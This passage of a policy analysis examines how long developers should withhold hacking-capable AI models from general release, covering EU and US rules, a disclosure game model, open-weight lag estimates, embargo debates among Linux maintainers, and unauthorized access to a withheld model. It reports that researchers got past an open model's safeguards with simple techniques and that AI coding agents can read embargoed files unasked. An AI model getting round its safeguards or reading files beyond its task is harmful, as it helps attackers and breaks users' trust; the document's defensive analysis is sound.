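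Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training computation, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will reach this threshold, and the Commission should normally receive the notice before release. But the Commission learns from the notice only that the model is very large. If a developer discovers in the last week of testing that its model can break into banks' computer systems, Article 52 doesn't require it to send a second notice.

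Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, which could still mean the same day. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, restrict the model, and fine its developer. These powers are stronger on paper than anything in the American order, though they don't establish routine inspections before release.

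California's law relies mainly on publication. A developer must publish its report on a new frontier model before or at the same time as it deploys the model, so officials may learn of the model when the public does. The closest the law comes to private notice is requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless the two agree on another schedule. Such a summary might describe a model months before its release. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York will require other incidents to be reported within 72 hours, sooner than California does, but in both states these reports are required only after an incident has occurred.

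European institutions have so far relied more on invitations than on legal powers for access to Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, two months before the Commission could demand access under the Act. Later that month the Commerce Department's directive shut foreign partners out of Mythos 5, and European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If the Commission demanded access to a model while Washington barred foreign nationals from using it, the developer could not obey both.

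## Setting the length of the delay

Executive Order 14409 does not specify how long trusted partners have a model before general release. Standing deadlines in software security range from 14 to 90 days. The AI field has no standard period, and developers have held models back for between 11 days and about nine months.

### Why the best software deadline is neither zero nor infinite

CERT/CC and Project Zero chose their periods of 45 and 90 days from experience. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a body such as CERT/CC sets a protected period before publication, and the vendor decides when to release its patch. The best period is longer than zero because users suffer when attackers learn of a flaw that has no patch, but it is finite because a vendor with no deadline takes too long while its customers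 bear most of the harm.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose a repair costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes, so that a patch in 60 days costs $60,000 and a patch in 90 days costs $40,000. Until there is a patch, attacks cause $1,000 of harm a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of that harm, through complaints and lost sales, and releases the patch on the day that minimizes its own total cost.

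| When the flaw becomes public | Day of the patch | Cost of the repair | Harm from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 60 | $60,000 | $600,000 | $660,000 |
| After 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| After 90 days | 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Only when the vendor is ready | 190 | $19,000 | $190,000 | $209,000 |

Immediate publication makes the vendor work as fast as a 60-day deadline does, but it exposes users to open attack the whole time. Without a deadline, the vendor takes more than six months. Moving the deadline from 60 days to 90 adds only $10,000 in costs, so in this example having a reasonable deadline matters much more than getting it exactly right.

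The right length of delay also depends on how easily attackers can find flaws. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) analyses a game in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw it fixes. In that game, disclosure can be the best policy only if an attacker can search for zero-days with little effort. If searching is hard, the attacker might never have found the flaw without help. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for short embargoes on individual flaws.

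### Who has a reason to hurry

A deadline for disclosing a software flaw puts pressure on the people who can fix it. When a developer holds back a model, by contrast, its partners do most of the repair work, and they lose little if general release slips. A browser maker with early access to Mythos Preview had good reasons to fix its browser but no reason to want the early-access period to end. A security company might even have wanted the period to last, since its smaller competitors didn't have the model.

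While it waits, the developer gives up sales and may lose customers to a rival. This pushes it to release the model whether or not the partners have finished, though the pressure is weaker if the developer can charge a high price for restricted access.

A release date announced in advance could serve as a deadline, since partners would know when attackers might get the model. But partners might not believe the developer would keep to the date. When Project Zero publishes a flaw without a patch, it exposes the users of one product. A developer that released its model on schedule while an important partner was running late would expose that partner's users and the users of every product whose maintainers did not have early access. Most partners would therefore expect the developer to postpone.

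It is therefore better to set a deadline for each flaw than for the model's release. If a partner finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the usual 90 days can start when the partner reports it, and the model's developer can keep the release date flexible. This doesn't cover flaws that partners find in their own products, because no outsider has a list of them. The developer could cover those by requiring partners to agree to a repair deadline before they get access to the model.

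### A game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the developer's decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. The developer goes first and chooses a window, W, the number of weeks for which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The paper uses "embargo" to mean withholding the model from everyone, including the defender, for all 48 weeks of the game, which differs from the term's meaning in software security.

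The attacker and the defender then race over the same flaw, or over two or three. Each can attempt one step a week, with a fixed chance of success that depends on the model they use.

- The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also work backwards from the patch to an exploit without having found the flaw.
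- The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping takes a week and always succeeds.

Users then install the patch at a steady rate of about a ninth of all machines a week, whichever models the two sides have. The damage from an attack depends on how many machines are still exposed. A week of attacks does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and half a unit if half the machines have it.

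Defender welfare is the total damage, counted as a negative number, minus a small charge for each step the defender takes. The laboratory's payoff is:

payoff = defender welfare − (cost of one week's delay × W)

An embargo counts as 48 weeks of delay. Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards from the last week, finding each side's best move at every point, and repeat this for every possible window. The laboratory picks the window with the highest payoff.

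### One flaw, week by week

The calculation needs a success rate for each step. These are the weekly rates for the two Anthropic models that matter most here.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work backwards from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

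A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes an average of 1/0.31 weeks, or about 3.2. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs about 3.2 weeks to find the flaw and 3.8 to write an exploit, for a total of about 7.1 (totals are rounded after adding). A defender with the same model needs 3.2 weeks to find the flaw, 3.2 to write the patch, 2.7 to test it and 1 to ship it, for a total of about 10.2. Users need another nine weeks to install the patch everywhere.

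The same arithmetic works for other pairs of models. The times below are averages in weeks from the start of the race.

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships the patch | All machines have the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | 43.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 22.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 19.2 |
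| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | 19.2 |

If both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender gets faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender switches, the patch ships a week and a half before the attacker is ready. Many machines are still exposed then, but the number falls every week.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete. Their rates suggest the advantage is also quite new. With GPT-4o, the defender would have shipped first on average, because writing an exploit with that model took so long.

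Chance can make an attacker much faster or slower than the average. At these rates, an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 54% chance of having an exploit within six weeks, compared with 28% for one limited to Opus 4.6. The chance with Opus 4.6 rises to about 64% after twelve weeks. Withholding the new model therefore helps less each week, because more attackers will already have an exploit from the old one.

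### The windows the game recommends

The full calculation gives similar results to the averages. With the same model on both sides, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and changed defender welfare only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A full embargo doesn't put the defender ahead either, because both sides keep the older model.

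With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this window improved defender welfare by 3.48 and cut the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the median window was 12 weeks. The window is probably longer with two flaws because the defender must repair both, one at a time, while the attacker can do damage with either.

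To test how robust the result was, Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random and solved the one-flaw game 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Some period of early access for defenders was best in 80% to 95% of the runs. The step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview had the 95% figure, and the middle 80% of its early-access windows ran from 9 to 15 weeks. Early access reduced attacks by 23% on average for that step, but by only 14% for the smaller advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

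Of the rates compared, those for writing and testing patches had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded, so a developer can help with that work as well as wait. If help with testing doubled the success rate of that step, a defender with Mythos Preview would ship a patch about 1.4 weeks sooner. Halving the time users take to install the patch would save 4.5 weeks, but the developer has little control over that.

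### How far to trust the numbers

Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates rather than measuring them. They had the language model GPT-5.1 play five security specialists, gave each one benchmark results and the developers' own reports, and averaged their estimates. Benchmarks show whether a model can complete a task, not how often a criminal gang would complete one in a week. Because all five specialists were played by the same model, they probably shared its mistakes. The robustness runs varied the rates only as far as the five estimates differed, so the 95% figure understates the uncertainty.

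At least one of the panel's rates looks wrong. Its rate for Mythos Preview implies that turning a patch into an exploit takes more than three weeks, yet Landolt and colleagues note that this time has fallen to hours. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that an openly available model could turn Firefox fixes into exploits before users received the fixes. The rate had little effect on the results within the range that Landolt and colleagues tested. It might matter more if attackers need only a few hours, because releasing the patch would then trigger the attacks.

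Nine weeks is probably too short a time for installing patches. It comes from an industry figure of 63 days, the average time software companies take to fix a known flaw, but the game treats it as the time by which every machine has the patch. If machines receive the patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, the average wait is only four and a half weeks. For the average to be nine weeks, reaching every machine would have to take 18 weeks, and full protection from a single flaw would then take about 28 weeks instead of 19.

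Landolt and colleagues chose a cost of delay of 0.05 a week, a twentieth of the damage from a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw, because values near that make the laboratory's choice non-trivial. At this rate, a 24-week window costs 1.2 and gains 3.48. At 0.145 a week, the cost would cancel the whole gain, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile. They acknowledge that the calculation supports early access but not a precise duration. They also note that a laboratory weighing its own costs may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

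The limit of three flaws is harder to interpret. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with early access to Mythos Preview, far more than the game covers. A real company has many engineers who can work in parallel, so the window it needs depends on how many flaws each engineer has to fix. A volunteer who maintains a program alone is close to the game's single defender, and would need a very long window to fix even ten serious flaws.

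The game also has only one defender, who always gets the new model. During Glasswing, most defenders didn't have the model and benefited from the window mainly through fixes that others made.

Finally, the game does not include the risk of a leak. If there were a 2% chance each week that an attacker got hold of the model, the chance of a leak would be about 22% over 12 weeks and 38% over 24. This added risk is a reason to prefer the shorter window when the extra weeks would achieve little.

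The qualitative result holds despite most of this. Giving defenders a capability first is better than giving it to both sides at once whenever attackers are close behind, and the useful period is more likely to be months than days. The 24-week figure is much less certain.

### Rivals as the upper limit

The game's most serious omission is other developers. In the game, the attacker uses the old model until the laboratory releases the new one. In reality, the head start ends when attackers can get an equally capable model from anyone, and delaying the release beyond that point mostly deprives honest users of the new model.

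A rival's closed model doesn't completely end the head start, because its developer can filter requests and ban users, which attackers still have to get around. But the model can take customers away, which makes further delay more expensive. Once a comparable model is available with open weights, attackers no longer have to get past a developer's safeguards, so the time until then is a reasonable upper limit on a useful delay.

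Open-weight models now trail the best closed models at hacking by roughly four to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

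American testers reached a similar figure for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a longer lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

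Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so open models may be further behind than those tests suggest. A developer worried about hacking should use the hacking figures in any case.

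These lags measure the time between public releases. A developer has its model for some time before release, so its head start is a little longer than the lag. Holding the model back may also slow rivals down, because they can't train their own models on its outputs until they can use it.

### How long the Glasswing head start lasted

In June 2026 Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By 29 September such models had arrived, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Z.ai had released its weights at the end of August, about 143 days, or 20 weeks, after the Glasswing announcement on 7 April.

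Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and two models can have the same kind of ability without being equally strong. If Lee and Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was closer to the best closed models of early 2026 than to Mythos Preview. The head start would then have lasted somewhat longer, but probably not beyond 4 November, when Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of roughly 20 to 30 weeks, plus a few more weeks for those that had used Mythos Preview before April.

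At the panel's rates, 20 weeks is just enough time for a partner to fix one flaw and for every user to install the patch. If installation takes twice as long, as the 63-day average implies, even 30 weeks leaves little spare time. Organisations that joined in June had about nine weeks less than the first group.

### Planning with a short lag

Suppose a developer expects a comparable open-weight model in 120 days, near the short end of the estimates. A partner that starts at once needs 71 days on average to ship a patch for one flaw. Users then have 49 days to install it, and at the game's rate 78% of machines are protected when the open-weight model appears. If the government first takes its full 30 days for review, users have only 19 days and 30% of machines are protected. When the lag is short, a month of review therefore leaves many more machines unprotected, unless the agencies use the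 time to start fixing flaws. The framework reportedly exempts open models, so their developers don't face this wait.

Partners should plan their work for the short end of the range. If they plan for seven months and the rival model arrives after four, the most dangerous flaws may still be unfixed, whereas if it arrives late, they have spare time. The developer can shorten or extend its own delay as it sees what rivals release, so it doesn't have to commit to four months. It can't undo a release that came too early.

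### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight developers have also delayed releases, but only briefly. Z.ai warned on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much, since Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Two weeks was also far too short for outsiders to patch anything.

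Moonshot relied more on changing the model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October that the model was available through Moonshot's own services and that the weights would follow by 4 November. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

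Removing the material made sense for a company about to lose control of its model, because the weakened ability stays weak in every copy until somebody retrains it. But the reduction was small compared with the improvement since Kimi K3, and the model still performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so defenders can't count on such cuts to give them much more time.

The model had caught up further in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on the day its weights came out, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model with the same overall score. Mythos 5 was 148 days old by then. The missing training material may explain part of the difference, but open models had tended to lag further in hacking even before Moonshot removed any material.

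### Delays in practice

The delays below are hard to compare directly because some are standing rules and others are single cases. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, so its delay is measured to the release of Fable 5. The dates for the earlier Kimi K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026).

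In software, the length of the delay depends mostly on how long the repair takes. Linux distributors, who start with a finished fix, get at most two weeks, while the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted seven months. Moonshot's delays were also about two weeks, although nobody outside the company had a finished fix to install. The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were still slightly less than the 71 days a partner needs to ship one patch at the panel's rates, so Fable 5's safeguards had to protect software that was not yet patched.

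| Case | Delay in days | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|
| **Software** | | |
| Linux distributors' list | At most 14 | Building, testing and packaging an existing fix |
| CERT/CC | 45 | Writing a fix |
| Project Zero | 90, or up to 30 after a timely patch | Writing a fix, then installing it |
| VirtualBox flaw, 2026 | 36 to the patch, 66 to the planned details | The same |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | 216 | Developing and testing updates across many companies |
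| **AI** | | |
| GPT-2, largest version, 2019 | About 265 | Studying misuse, building detectors and letting the public adjust |
| DNA screening weakness, 2023–25 | About 730 | Updating the screening tools |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5, 2026 | 63 | Finding and fixing flaws, and developing safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | About 30, then 13 | Government review, then use by about 20 approved companies |
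| Kimi K3 weights, 2026 | 11 | Announcing the model before anyone could download it |
| GLM-5.3 weights, 2026 | 14 (planned) | Testing and strengthening safety controls |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, 2026 | 12 | Use through Moonshot's own services before anyone could download the model |

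## Limiting what attackers learn during the delay

The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 helped defenders only as long as attackers did not learn the same things. Attackers can find a flaw independently, work it out from a patch, hear about it through a leak, or gain access to the withheld model. They can also learn from the developer's announcement what is worth trying.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

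Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery, and over a period of three months their results differ by a factor of ten or more.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when someone outside the group found it and made it public. Over the 14 years, 40% of the flaws were rediscovered, but the median was 5.76% for a single year and 0.87% for 90 days.

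In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined vendors' records of more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for serious flaws that two different parties had reported before the fix came out. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had such duplicate reports. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates came within a month of the first report.

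The last row of the table applies each rate to Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws, as if all of them had to stay secret for three months.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | Herr and colleagues, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found again within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Found again within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% | 21.9% |
| Expected rediscoveries among 271 flaws in three months | 2 | 26 | 55 |

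Much of the difference comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The private group collected flaws that worked in real attacks, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than other researchers do and use different methods. Vendors receive reports from many people who run similar automated tools on the same code, so duplicates are more likely. The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues would count a flaw as rediscovered if two researchers reported it to Google in the same week, whereas Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws in a secret collection were also publicly known.

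Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that the risk from rival intelligence agencies could be lower than Ablon and Bogart's figures, because agencies may search in different places. Clary also points out that the figures leave out theft.

For a single flaw, any of these rates might justify a 90-day embargo, but a large batch is much harder to keep secret. Even at 0.87%, the chance that someone finds at least one of 271 flaws within 90 days is about 91%, if the discoveries are independent. A company with hundreds of flaws should therefore start with the flaws that are easiest to find and release each patch when it is ready, instead of saving them all for one large update.

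AI has probably raised rediscovery rates. Rediscovery used to require a second skilled person who happened to look in the same place, but now thousands of people can ask the same model the same question about the same code. According to *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, a summary from the Linux news site LWN, maintainers are seeing different people find the same flaw while it is still under embargo. This observation comes from people handling the reports and isn't a measured rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 2017 figures.

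### Could public models find the Mythos flaws?

If attackers can find a flaw with a model they already have, withholding a better one does little to keep that flaw secret. Three security companies tested whether publicly available models could find flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview. They could test only the few flaws that Anthropic had described publicly after the vendors fixed them, including the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, a related operating system.

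Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the models the most help. He works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. He extracted the faulty function (a short section of a program), explained its purpose and asked eight models to assess it. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports one test in which five models received a whole file with no indication of where the problem was, and a second test with only the function. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the models also started from a file, but divided it into parts and examined each separately.

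| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function and an explanation of its context | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 explained it fully |
| Semgrep, first test | The whole file | No complete answer from any of 5 models | No complete answer |
| Semgrep, second test | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the kind of flaw every time | Complete answers were rare, 1 in 8 for Opus 4.6 |
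| Vidoc Security | The file, which the models divided up themselves | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in 3 of 3 attempts | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |

Fort's result is the weakest evidence about rediscovery, because an attacker doesn't know which function to isolate. Many of the models he tested also raised false alarms. When he gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort acknowledges that his tests do not show that these models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

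In the other two tests, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. The most likely explanation is that Vidoc divided the code into parts, which made the model look closely at each one. So a failed attempt with a simple prompt is weak evidence that a more careful person would fail with the same model.

Both tests still revealed the file's name, and an operating system has thousands of files. At Vidoc Security's cost of up to $30 a file, scanning 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000, which is too much for most amateurs but not for a state. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports a follow-up without this hint, in which small models scanning code without hand-picked extracts repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, the easier of the two.

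All three companies sell security tools and benefit if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Epoch AI, a research group that sells no such tools, found mixed evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On tests that mostly measure writing exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Its lead in finding flaws was unclear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 average in May, but the organisations had also started spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a download tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

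Withholding the model therefore probably hindered attackers more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. The evidence about finding flaws comes from only a handful of examples, because more than 99% of Anthropic's findings were still undisclosed when Vidoc Security ran its tests. Some of the undisclosed flaws may be much harder to find.

### Maintainers argue about embargoes

Open-source maintainers had to decide what to do before these questions were settled. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects including OpenStack, started a discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on the public oss-security mailing list. His projects were receiving a flood of reports from people using AI. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, and to stop handling them under embargo.

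Stanley explained the next day that he also had practical reasons. Coordinators were making more mistakes because they were overloaded, and some of those mistakes broke embargoes early. If he opened the reports to everyone, more people could help with the repairs.

Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should treat flaws found with a language model as already public, and the longtime Linux developer Willy Tarreau (2026) replied that he was increasingly doing so. In his view, "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He thought an attacker's determination mattered more than the strength of the model, since a patient person can run a small model many times. Renaud Allard (2026) went further and wrote that embargoes had always been a poor idea.

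Greg Dahlman (2026) objected that the cost of finding a flaw varies enormously. One person may find a flaw with a free model on a small home computer, while Anthropic may spend tens of thousands of dollars to find another. Some of Stanley's colleagues made a similar point. Dahlman also argued that dropping the embargo wouldn't get either flaw fixed faster, because emergencies interrupt the people doing the repairs.

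A policy of immediate openness is meant to speed up reports, but it may also discourage some people from sending them. A participant posting as ROI AI (2026) had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports and said that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. One, a serious flaw, had become public against the reporter's wishes, and the reporter would not have sent it had he known that would happen.

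Stanley ended up near the middle and would keep reminding colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary. By 20 May, according to Coopersmith, maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed to share Stanley's doubts.

By then, the kernel's developers had changed their rules. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that several people kept sending the same AI-found bugs to a private list where none of them could see the others' reports. He wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reports. New guidance, mostly Tarreau's work, arrived with Linux 7.1 in May, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

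The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers regularly report the same bug to the team, often on the same day. The finder should offer the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, to maintainers privately rather than publish it. The developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. For other bugs, they may hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

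The guidance drops secrecy about the bug but keeps some about how to trigger it. This is sensible for the kernel because thousands of people scan it with the same tools. It makes less sense when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw using a model that almost nobody else has, but the guidance makes no exception for that case.

A partner could settle many of these cases before agreeing to an embargo by running several public models over the code that contains the flaw, in parts and without hints. If one of them finds the flaw, the partner should assume that attackers can too. If none does, a longer embargo is more reasonable, but the partner should repeat the test when a new model comes out.

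### Embargoed text in AI tools

Stanley also worried about maintainers pasting embargoed text into AI services. Many of his developers relied on these services to write patches, and some resisted being told to stop. If the company behind a service trains its next model on their conversations, the model might reveal the flaw to someone else.

A short embargo is likely to end before information shared under it reaches a public AI model. Colleagues told Stanley that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, and his projects' embargoes last at most 90 days. Dahlman made the same argument about the 14-day limit on the Linux distributors' list. The argument would have been weaker for Meltdown and Spectre, whose embargo lasted seven months. Stanley also doubted that every service took that long, or would continue to.

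Some business contracts promise that the company will not train on a customer's text. Stanley was not sure that every company was competent enough to keep the promise. Such a contract also doesn't prevent a breach of the company's stored conversations.

Dahlman thought the tools built around the models were probably the greater risk. He quoted the makers of Cursor, a popular coding tool, as saying that its agent could read files without asking. A maintainer might ask it to tidy up unrelated code and not notice that it had also read an embargoed report in the next folder.

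A complete ban on using AI models with embargoed files would slow the repairs. Anthropic advises defenders to use models to sort bug reports, remove duplicates and draft patches (quoted by Jeffrey Walton, 2026). Maintainers can get much of this help more safely by keeping embargoed files on a separate machine and running a model there. A project without the equipment for that could at least insist on a contract that forbids training on the files.

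### Fixes that give the flaw away

Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, and AI has made this faster. In open-source projects, attackers can start earlier, because the fix is often visible before there is an update to install.

Tarreau's answer was to remove unnecessary details from the notes that accompany each change, merge the fix and release it quickly. In a message that Greg KH (2026) quotes, Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from the people who build Linux into other products. They don't have time to examine every change in every project, so without a warning they miss some fixes.

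Perez probably has the better argument now. Vague notes hide fixes from an attacker who searches them for words such as "security", but a model can read the code and judge what a change does. An attacker who needs only one usable flaw can have a model check a thousand changes. A distributor, who is responsible for many projects at once, depends on the notes to know which fixes are urgent.

Releasing a fix quickly does more to limit what attackers learn than describing it vaguely. A project can prepare and test the fix in private, then publish the code, the update and a clear security notice on the same day. The testing has to stay private in practice, since a surge of work on Linux helped outsiders guess at Meltdown. If several products share the flaw, their makers should release together, because the first patch reveals the flaw in the others.

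### Leaks and unauthorised access

News of Mythos leaked in March 2026, before Anthropic had announced the model. Outsiders were later able to use the model itself, which was a more serious failure.

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor, according to Fortune (2026). They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. It also quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access through the systems of one of its vendors.

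No attack is known to have resulted from the group's access to Mythos, and the group apparently acted more out of curiosity than criminal intent. But the head start over the group lasted less than a day. It is also worrying that the public learned about the group from a journalist two weeks later. Anthropic may have had its own suspicions before then, but its statement mentioned only that it was investigating a report. The group showed its access to Bloomberg, which an intelligence service would not have done. By June, US officials were worried that a group linked to China had obtained Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner.

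The contractor matters because lists of partners leave such people out. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations in April, but staff at those organisations and at Anthropic's own suppliers could also expose the model. A developer that estimates the risk of a leak from the number of partners will underestimate it.

Several measures would have made this kind of access harder to gain or easier to notice. The developer can give each user a separate account that works only on approved devices, and apply the same checks to contractors as to partners. It can also compare each account's activity with the work the partner said it would do. If a testing firm's account is never used to look at code, the developer has reason to call the firm. If each recipient of a written report gets a slightly different version, the sender can at least trace a leaked copy.

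Theft can do far more damage than rediscovery, because a thief may take a whole collection of flaws at once. A group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and one of the flaws they revealed made the WannaCry worm possible, as Herr and colleagues note. A developer should therefore not keep the full details of every partner's unfixed flaws in one place. A central list helps remove duplicates, but the full details can stay with whoever is fixing each flaw.

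### What an announcement gives away

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. It described some fixed flaws in detail and explained in general terms how it had organised the search. Within two days, Fort had published his tests of cheap public models on the same flaws, and attackers could have run similar tests.

An announcement like this can show attackers that a goal is within reach and suggest where to look, and it may describe a method they can copy. Fort's company had been finding flaws with AI since the middle of 2025 and recognised Anthropic's method as close to its own, so skilled groups probably learned little. Beginners couldn't use Mythos Preview in any case. The announcement would mainly have helped people between these extremes, who could run such a search with a public model but had not thought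 it worth the money.

Rival developers also gained little that mattered to security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already two to three months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's comparison, so OpenAI didn't need to learn from Anthropic that the goal was achievable.

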